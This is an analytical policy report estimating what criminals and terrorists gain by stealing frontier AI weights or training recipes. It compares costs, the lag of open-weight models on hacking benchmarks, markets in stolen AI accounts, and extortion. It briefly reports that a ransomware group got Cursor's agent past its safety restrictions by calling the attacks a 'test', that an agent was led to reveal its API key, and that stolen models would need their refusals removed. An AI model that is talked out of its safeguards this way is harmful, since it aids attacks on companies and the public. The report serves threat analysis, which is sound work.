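DeepSeek's R1 shows how cheap post-training can be. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and then R1 on the same GPUs for about 80 hours. Preparing examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the 2.788 million used to train V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate V3's cost, post-training cost about $290,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3.

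The gain was large for the price. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from a conventional model to a reasoning model is worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. Even at $3 an hour, the $1 million gang could have paid for R1's post-training twice. With the method stolen in late 2024, V3 to start from, and engineers who could run reinforcement learning on 512 GPUs, it could have built a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek published the method in January 2025, so attackers no longer needed to steal it.

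More specialised post-training now costs even less. The dollar figures in the table below are based on an assumed price per GPU-hour of $3 for *CantoneseLLM v2* and *Glasseek* and $2 for DeepSeek. The other two figures are the developers' own.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final training run | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training with R1-Zero | 147,000 | $290,000 |
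| *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with failed attempts | 2,472 | $7,400 |
| *Glasseek*, a search agent | 1,776 | $5,300 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, a research agent | 753 | $1,700 |

*Glasseek* (2026) is a published recipe for turning a downloaded 9-billion-weight model into an agent that searches for information. The figure for DeepScaleR, an open reasoning project from 2025, comes from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*.

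*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to research a question and write up the answer, offers the most useful comparison for putting a value on a recipe. With more detailed scoring of the agent's work, its model needed 140 rounds of reinforcement learning to match an earlier system, DR Tulu, which had taken 1,900 (they averaged 68.3 and 68.2, respectively, over three benchmarks). The total cost fell about 17-fold, from more than $30,000 to about $1,700.

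The 17-fold multiplier saves less than $30,000 here, and any gang that could hire someone to use the better method could probably have paid for the worse one. A small group gains little from making a cheap step cheaper. A stolen post-training method matters to such a group mainly when it produces an ability that no published method can produce at a price the group can afford.

### How far post-training can take a downloaded model

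The starting model limits how capable a model the thief can build with a stolen recipe. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do and teaches it little new. Distillation shows a similar limit. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

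OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss-120b improved the model in biology but barely in hacking. This is probably the closest public test of what a thief could do with a leading post-training recipe, though OpenAI's best unpublished methods might have achieved more.

The kind of post-training that leading developers now do is also expensive. Epoch AI says that good reasoning across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error in practice environments that the developer has to build. Even in the small *CantoneseLLM v2* project, reinforcement learning took five times as many GPU-hours as all the other training combined. A thief who steals a method like this from a frontier developer also needs the environments and the GPUs, so RAND's condition applies again.

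A thief who wants one narrow ability has a better chance. According to Epoch AI, efficiency gains from training on a stronger model's outputs can be much bigger for specific skills than for broad capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that fairly small, well-chosen sets of examples can make a model much more reliable in a particular field. They also list methods that save memory by adjusting only a small number of added weights. A criminal or terrorist group that wanted help with one task could afford this kind of training. The projects in the table show that such training is cheap, but none of them measured a dangerous ability, so they don't show that it would produce a weapon.

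Inference methods that improve answers are the clearest exception to the rule, because they need no training. They include ways of wording a request, software that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools such as search, and systems that look up relevant documents before the model answers. One person with a downloaded model could use a stolen method like these immediately. But outsiders can often see that a developer is using something new. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models as an insight that others easily noticed and reverse-engineered, and Epoch AI notes that several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A thief may therefore get such a method only months sooner than by reverse-engineering it.

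Other inference methods make a model cheaper to run, such as rounding its weights or using a small model to draft text for a large one. These also need little or no training, but their value depends on how much the thief spends on inference. Halving the running cost of the trillion-weight model would save a small team about $210,000 a year, and a company running a hundred copies about $21 million.

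Someone who steals a pre-training recipe, such as a better architecture, a better data mix or a more stable way to train on 100,000 GPUs, generally can't add it to a model that somebody else has already trained. They have to pay for a full training run from scratch, or find a buyer who can.

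## How much does theft add when strong models can be downloaded for free?

Anyone with the chips and staff to run a stolen frontier model could run an open-weight model instead, with no risk of punishment for theft. A thief therefore gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best open-weight model they could run.

An attacker who wants a model that can turn public security fixes into browser attacks doesn't need to steal one, because a free model can already do this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

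### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI's four-month average comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

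That test is generous to open models, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Epoch AI thinks its method may still understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because the index leaves out models that developers have not released. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

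*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using a different index. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows each day until the next strong open release shortens it. Several flagship open models since 2024 arrived roughly two to six months behind.

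Other methods give longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring.

Some people expect the lag to vanish, but as of June 2026 its average over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. For that reason Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, doubted his own finding that the trend in one popular index would bring the gap to zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figure for that date, on a related index, is 93 days.

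### How the edge runs out

These studies count the lag from the day a closed model becomes public, so the date of the theft matters as much as the lag:

*months of edge = lag − months between release and theft*

A theft before release makes the last term negative, which adds to the edge. With a four-month lag, weights stolen one month after release stay ahead of every free model for about three months, while weights stolen three months before release stay ahead for about seven.

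| Time of theft | Edge with a 4-month lag | Edge with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 7 months | 10 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| One month after release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Four months after release | none | 3 months |

The thief can't use all of that time. If it takes a month to find chips and write serving software for an unfamiliar architecture, a three-month lead gives only two months of use. The stolen model's advantage also shrinks with each good open release. Once the developer has released the model, anyone can pay for an account or steal one, so the stolen copy adds only the uses that the developer's safeguards would have blocked.

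A stolen model costs more to use than an open-weight one. Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 from DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $46 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A thief has to rent whole servers, which cost $1,920 for a 40-hour week in the earlier example.

Someone who can't afford servers faces a bigger gap than the averages suggest, unless they use a hosted model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests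 running it on at least 64 chips. But someone without that hardware couldn't run a stolen model of similar size either.

### Why an average can mislead about one dangerous ability

An index averages over mathematics, coding, general knowledge and many other abilities. Someone who wants to break into a network cares about one of these, and open models may trail the frontier by more or less in that ability than they do on the index.

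Open-weight models seem to be further behind on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

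AISI therefore gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they have no active defenders. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of what it is doing during a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns against applying the result to anything other than hacking.

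In a later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index built only from hacking tests. The lag was longer than Epoch AI's general average and consistent with the upper end of the range.

A model can be slightly behind in general ability but much further behind on a specific task. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's index. AISI and CAISI also tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning real software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder describes the test set as 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Forkast (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3, 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading US models. A thief who judged by the general index would have expected stolen weights to be modestly better than Kimi K3, but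 the stolen model could have scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

The error can also overstate what theft adds. According to Mozilla's report, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Someone who wanted help with ordinary programming would have gained very little by stealing Opus.

Jack Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well to unfamiliar work, which could explain the uneven results. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in the difference, but the AISI results fit his description.

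All these lags are also backward-looking, since they measure how long ago closed frontier models reached the level open models have now. A thief takes today's frontier model, and nobody knows yet when an open model will match it. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its lag of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

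### Models that nobody can download

The worked example assumes that the victim releases the model. But the journalists Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5 from the public, and OpenAI withheld the full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra.

A model that its developer has withheld is a better target for theft than one already on sale, for two reasons. A thief can't get its abilities by paying for an account, and its edge over open models lasts until some open developer independently reaches the same ability, with no release date from which to count that time. If the model has no public scores, outsiders can't measure the size of the edge.

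Developers also hold models like this for ordinary reasons, such as testing before a release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* describes one case from November 2026. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models, which no customer had access to, to find a new method for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. The method poses no practical threat to current systems.

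Stolen weights also give a bigger edge if the free models get worse, which began to look possible in autumn 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

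After Moonshot's change, the general lag may now be an even poorer guide to hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open model on Raschka's index, but Moonshot deliberately weakened its offensive skills. It is uncertain how long those skills will stay weak, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

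If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, their existing models would remain available but slowly go out of date. The best new downloads would be American. Raschka put the leading one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind on 3 December, so the lag would grow from about three months towards six. Weights stolen a month after release would stay ahead of free downloads for about five months instead of two.

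The restrictions also create new targets for theft. Nobody had a reason to steal Qwen weights that Alibaba gave away, but the flagship now exists only on machines that Alibaba controls or trusts. If Tencent kept a version of Hy4 with its hacking functions intact, that version is a target too. However, China's rules are still a draft, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August after a security review, so the supply of strong open models may continue.

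### Is a head start of a few months worth stealing?

Theft may soon add little. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of the company AiEnsured, told NDTV in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that "soon there won't be a gap at all". If he is right, nearly everyone would have no reason to take on the expense and risk of stealing a model that is already on sale, because a competitor would soon give away an equivalent. Theft would still give an attacker an edge if the weights were stolen before release or the model was never released.

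Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, answers a similar argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay written soon after GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025. He uses "security doomers" to mean people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from skilled state attackers, or that the protection would slow research too much to be worth it. He agrees with much of their case, including that security is hard, that companies can't accept being slowed by half, and that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He also thinks many models don't need strict protection.

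Brundage rejects the idea that weights hardly matter because DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, for a few million dollars. He says the true cost was much higher, and that GPT-4.5 had cost far more to train and would be more capable once OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it. He argues that some weights will always be worth guarding, because they cost billions or because the model does very sensitive work. He gives a similar reply about distillation. Brundage expected American companies to be further ahead by the time DeepSeek could afford models as expensive as GPT-4.5, provided that the United States kept its controls on chip exports. Epoch AI's estimates of the average gap, three months and then four, support his view that a gap would persist, but show at most a slight widening.

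How much a thief gains from a few months' lead depends on what they want to do with it. AISI calls the lag between closed models and equally good open ones "preparation time". During it, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaws. A theft takes that time away. A stolen model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than an equally good open model that can be downloaded for free a few months later, because defenders may have fixed many of the flaws by then.

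Attackers can also move faster than the people they attack. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models also help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Papadatos calls this argument overstated. Delangue's point is a good reason to publish models, but it doesn't make a stolen frontier model less useful to an attacker whose targets have only open models.

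A three-month lead could therefore be enough for a hacking campaign. It helps a two-year project much less, because a free model would catch up early on. The exception is a project that would have failed without the stolen model solving a problem in those three months. Theft is most likely to be pointless for released models and ordinary uses, and least likely to be for withheld models with a dangerous ability that no open model has.

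### Recipes that nobody needs to steal

A stolen recipe gives an attacker less of an advantage when similar methods have been published or other developers have worked them out independently. No index measures how far public methods trail secret ones, so the evidence is indirect.

Open-weight developers often publish their methods as well as their weights. Moonshot released a technical report with Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reports, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 described how to train a reasoning model. Raschka found that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score. An equal score does not prove that DeepSeek had found the same method, but Brundage notes that its approach was similar to the one OpenAI had shown a few months before. Someone who stole OpenAI's method on the day it announced o1 would have had a lead of about four months over DeepSeek's free instructions,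 and a theft a year earlier would have been worth far more.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support the same conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's Capabilities Index after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Grok 4, a closed model released by xAI six months earlier, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels both closed-model estimates speculative, and Moonshot may have saved some compute by training on other models' outputs. Even so, a thief who stole the Grok 4 recipe in mid-2025 and was still using it in 2026 would probably have done better to copy Moonshot's methods.

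Other parts of the recipe stay secret for longer. Developers typically withhold the training data, as they did with R1 and gpt-oss. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe required for open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A thief would therefore probably gain most from stealing the data pipeline.

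The hacking results suggest another gap in public knowledge. If Kimi K3 is close to the frontier in general but far behind in writing exploits, leading US developers may know something about training that skill that Moonshot does not. Their models could also be bigger, or they could have spent more compute on having the models practice writing exploits. A stolen recipe would then be of little help to anyone without similar resources.

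Secret methods also get out without a break-in because, as Brundage points out, employees take them when they change companies. He suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, although he thinks some are worth guarding for a while. A competitor may be able to hire someone who knows the recipe, which makes stealing it less valuable.

A stolen model does not improve while free models do, so it loses its advantage once one of them overtakes it. A stolen training recipe stops giving the thief an advantage over others once the method becomes public, but the thief keeps the models trained with it in the meantime and whatever the staff learned from building them.

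## What do criminals gain?

A gang that never trains a model can't use most of what is in a training recipe. It needs weights to make money by committing crimes with the model or selling access to it. But it can sell either weights or a recipe, or make the developer pay to keep them private. Criminals have already tried to sell code and data taken from AI companies.

### Crimes that need no stolen model

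Criminals already use publicly available AI models to break into companies. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) describes how the ransomware group Aurora got past the safety restrictions on the AI agent in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, and used it to attack seven companies. Google investigated another attacker, apparently also after money, who built a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

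Gangs can also get free software that turns a model into a hacking agent. One such program, ARTEX, gives a language model hacking tools, a shared record of what it has found and a planner that divides a break-in among several agents. Google has seen extortion gangs use it since late August 2026, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. Gangs that can get ARTEX have less reason to steal an AI company's methods for building agents.

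A much bigger ARTEX campaign in October was espionage. Ding and Anderson mention attacks with a DeepSeek model on organisations in 14 countries. The security company CrowdStrike attributes these attacks to Vapor Panda, a China-linked spying group. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group went after more than 200 organisations in 11 days and probably got into about 140, though CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine. A human operator directed the agents, which could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. Criminals can get the same software and a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind a separate series of ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

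The model costs little. In one Vapor Panda break-in, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI gives for hosted open-weight models, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $640 with GLM-5.2, not counting the agents' output. Both are well below the $1,920 weekly server rent in the earlier example of a stolen model.

Free models are good enough for much fraud, but criminals use the leading commercial models for it anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among the uses of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some models sold to criminals also rely on commercial ones. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertise as independent, runs on commercial models whose restrictions have been bypassed.

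### The trade in stolen accounts

Criminals who want a leading model can buy someone else's access to it. Google's analysts found accounts for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Okta, which sells login security, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that discounts sometimes reach 70% to 90%, and traces the supply to fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts.

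The most expensive thefts involve API keys, the codes that let a company's software send requests to a model and charge them to the company's account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how some criminals break into companies while others run "LLM Mixers", services that collect and resell the stolen access. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts think Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers used a victim's access to send more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

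A single stolen key can be worth more than the $420,000 a year it costs to rent servers for the trillion-weight model. An attacker found an exposed control page for an AI agent at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and got the agent to reveal its key. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* says the attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000.

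A gang selling access to a stolen model would have to compete with these services while paying for its own chips. Renting two servers costs $35,000 a month, so at Jet Night's price the gang would need about 580 subscribers just to cover the rent. Two servers could also hardly keep up with the workload of Jet Night's supplier, which was making at least 17 calls a second. Each call cost the victim about $2, so it probably involved a lot of text.

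Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by serving a stolen model to the public, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs per user. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers unusually good value, but expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model and winning the customers back. That response would not work if the developer had withheld the model because of its hacking abilities, since criminal customers would want those abilities without safeguards, which the developer could not offer.

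### Would a gang's own copy be worth the expense?

Most gangs therefore have little reason to steal weights, because they can get cheap access to good models. But a stolen account, unlike a private copy, can be cut off. Jet Night has announced several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Okta reports in *Signing in without actually signing in* that some AI providers log hijacked users out automatically. Sellers have responded with "guaranteed access", a promise to replace a banned account for free. Access is also getting more expensive. Google found that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026.

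Buyers also have to trust the seller. Poison Claude, which sells cheap access to Anthropic's models, can see everything its customers type, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). A ransomware gang might not want another criminal to know its next targets.

Running a model privately solves both problems, but the gang can do that with an open-weight model. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like these models because they can run them locally and change their settings. Bans and nosy sellers therefore give the gang a reason to steal a model only when the free ones aren't good enough for the job.

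The remaining gain for criminals is access to hacking abilities that developers withhold from the public, such as those of Claude Mythos Preview. A gang could try to hijack the account of an organisation that Anthropic has approved, which would let it use the model without stealing the weights. But Anthropic would see the requests and could cut off access, so a stolen copy would be safer for the gang during a long hacking campaign.

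A successful ransomware gang could afford to rent the two servers, but a small fraud operation probably could not. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig says that a ransom can cost a victim millions of dollars, and one additional ransom of $1 million would cover more than two years' rent. Reliable figures for the income of individual gangs are hard to find. CrowdStrike (2025) estimates that one illegal marketplace, Huione Guarantee, processed $27 billion before authorities and companies disrupted it in 2025, but that figure counts payments among many buyers and sellers, so it is a poor guide to any one gang's profit.

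It is less clear that the stolen model would bring in the extra ransom. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that 67% of ransomware break-ins in the second quarter began with stolen login details, used on remote-access systems that companies had left exposed to the internet. Another 14% began with malware hidden in fake installers. A model that is very good at finding new software flaws would add little to these attacks. It would help a gang more against well-defended targets, or if the gang sold working attacks to others. But criminals have already used AI to build at least one working attack on a previously unknown flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's account of Google's research, so they may not need a stolen model even for this.

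Some gangs could avoid paying for hardware by using other people's machines. LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there. In one case from April 2026, an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful GPU servers at the victim's expense. In another, a suspected China-linked espionage group ran open-weight models inside clouds it had broken into, so its requests didn't go through the commercial providers that monitor for misuse.

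A gang could also run stolen weights on hijacked servers if it found enough GPUs, and would then pay almost nothing to use the model. But it could lose the servers as soon as the victim noticed the bill, and investigators could find a copy of the stolen model on them. Open-weight models are better suited to this kind of hijacking because they are already public.

### What stolen files sell for

A gang that doesn't want to run the weights could sell them. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but he doubts this figure, partly because open models are so close behind. He also assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would want to buy. There is no well-documented sale of frontier weights by a gang to check his figure against.

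But criminals have put prices on code and training data. In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories that it said it had taken from Mistral, a French AI developer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group asked for about $25,000 and described the files as code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The group promised to sell to only one buyer. Stealing such code is close to what RAND means by stealing algorithmic insights.

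Other offers give the price some context. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TeamPCP wanted at least $50,000 for the internal code of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Beazley Security reports that a malware developer offered the old source code of StealC, a program that steals passwords, for $60,000. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the hacking group Lapsus$ allegedly offered data from Mercor, which produces training data for leading AI developers, for $1 million.

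| Files on offer | Asking price |
|---|---|
| Mistral's internal code, about 450 repositories | $25,000 |
| GitHub's internal code, about 4,000 repositories | $50,000 or more |
| StealC, old source code | $60,000 |
| Mercor's data, about 4 terabytes | $1 million |

These are asking prices, and nobody has shown that a buyer paid any of them. The Mistral files may have been worth very little. Mistral confirmed the break-in but said that the stolen data did not come from its core repositories, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence at the time that the files were authentic. The asking price is therefore weak evidence of what a complete frontier recipe would sell for. In the earlier example, a tenfold more efficient recipe would save a company about $900 million on a single training run.

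A gang would struggle to collect much of that value because it has to prove that the recipe works. A cautious buyer would want to see the method before paying, but a buyer who has seen the important parts no longer needs to buy them. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. The gang also can't demonstrate the method by training a frontier model. Weights are easier to demonstrate, since a seller with servers can let a buyer test the model without handing over the file. But after the sale, the buyer can resell copies of the file.

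The Mercor offer suggests that training data may be the easiest part of a recipe to sell. A buyer can inspect a sample without getting the rest, and Lapsus$ offered the data on a non-exclusive basis, so it could have sold the same files repeatedly. Kannegieter calls $1 million a good deal, because Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce data. But outsiders don't know how much of that data was in the stolen files. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* describes about three of the four terabytes as video interviews and 211 gigabytes as a user database. The rest was source code. Mercor's customers worried most that the files might reveal how they select and label data and what they train their models to do. Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

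A gang that steals either weights or a recipe benefits from selling quickly, since both lose value with time. In ramimac's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, TeamPCP says that working with others, including Lapsus$, makes it easier to sell information quickly.

### Making the developer pay

A gang that demands a ransom doesn't have to prove what the stolen files are worth, because the victim already knows. It also doesn't need GPUs or AI specialists. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's investigators worked on several ransom cases in which attackers had stolen models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

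Extorting an AI company over stolen weights or recipes is a small extension of what ransomware gangs already do. Beazley Security found that a growing share of them had stopped encrypting victims' files and instead stole the data and demanded money. CrowdStrike (2026) counted 572 technology companies on the websites where gangs name their victims and threaten to leak their data.

A gang can also demand a ransom for weights it hasn't copied. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes ENCFORGE, a program that encrypts model weights and training data so that the owner can't use them. Sysdig, which discovered the program, had seen it used in only one attack. Sysdig puts the cost of rebuilding a model at $75,000 to $500,000, which fits the models that ordinary companies adapt for their own use. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE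 Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) points out that the program can't send files out. An offline backup would therefore remove most of the gang's leverage. A frontier developer with several copies of its weights would have more to fear from theft than from encryption.

Criminals who threaten to publish what they stole probably have more leverage with weights than with a recipe. Anyone with enough chips could run the published model, and other companies could sell access to it. The threat would be most serious if the developer had withheld the model because it judged the model's hacking or biology skills too dangerous to release. Publishing a recipe would also hurt the developer, because every rival could apply it to future models, but the damage would come more slowly and be harder for the developer to estimate. A threat to publish weights is much weaker if the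 developer already publishes them, as Mistral does with some of its models. Criminals might then gain more by threatening to release the developer's unpublished code.

A developer that pays the ransom can't check that the gang has deleted its copies, so paying might only delay publication or a secret sale. The more dangerous the model, the harder governments would look for the thieves. A gang that usually extorts hospitals and manufacturers might not want that much attention, which few ordinary ransom cases attract.

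TeamPCP invited Mistral to buy back its files and threatened to publish them for free if no buyer came forward within a week. If a gang carried out that threat with frontier weights, it would earn nothing from the release, though its next victim might take its threats more seriously. People who could neither pay the gang nor break into an AI company could then download the model.

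## What do terrorist groups gain?

A terrorist group may want only one successful attack, and it doesn't need a model that earns money or keeps it ahead of rivals. The gap in value between stolen weights and a stolen recipe is therefore wider for terrorists than for any other attacker. Stolen weights could help with the attack as soon as someone gets them running. A stolen frontier recipe is a plan for a training run that costs about $1 billion, which no known terrorist group could carry out. The group could try to sell the recipe but, like a criminal gang, would struggle to prove that it works.

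Terrorists who already risk prison or death for an attack have little reason to fear the penalty for theft. They have much more reason to fear discovery, which could end the plot, and breaking into an AI developer is likely to attract attention. A group might therefore prefer to receive weights that someone else has stolen.

Most terrorist attacks use guns or explosives and need no AI. Stolen weights matter mainly to the few groups that want to kill far more people, and most research on that danger concerns biological and chemical weapons.

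### From the file to an attack

Running the trillion-weight model from the earlier example on sixteen rented GPUs for 40 hours a week would cost about $100,000 a year. A group with wealthy supporters could pay that, though it would also need an engineer to set up the model and stop it from refusing requests. The group would then have a private adviser, but it would still have most of the work to do.

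| Stage | What a model could add | What the group would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explanations of published science, criticism of a plan | The judgement to tell good advice from bad |
| Getting supplies | Help with logistics | The materials and equipment |
| Production | Suggestions about why an attempt failed | A laboratory, practised hands and time |
| Testing and delivery | Help in interpreting results | Physical trials that work |
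| Staying hidden | Warnings about careless mistakes | Discipline over months or years |

A failure at any stage can end the project, so advice helps most at the stage where the group would otherwise have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages, or about a 3% chance overall. A model that raised the chance at one stage to 90% would raise the overall chance to just under 6%, while one that raised the chance at every stage to 70% would raise it to 17%. A model that is moderately useful at every stage could therefore be more dangerous than one that is extremely useful at only one.

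### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the production stage comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

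The team let 76 people use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. In the task that involved assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

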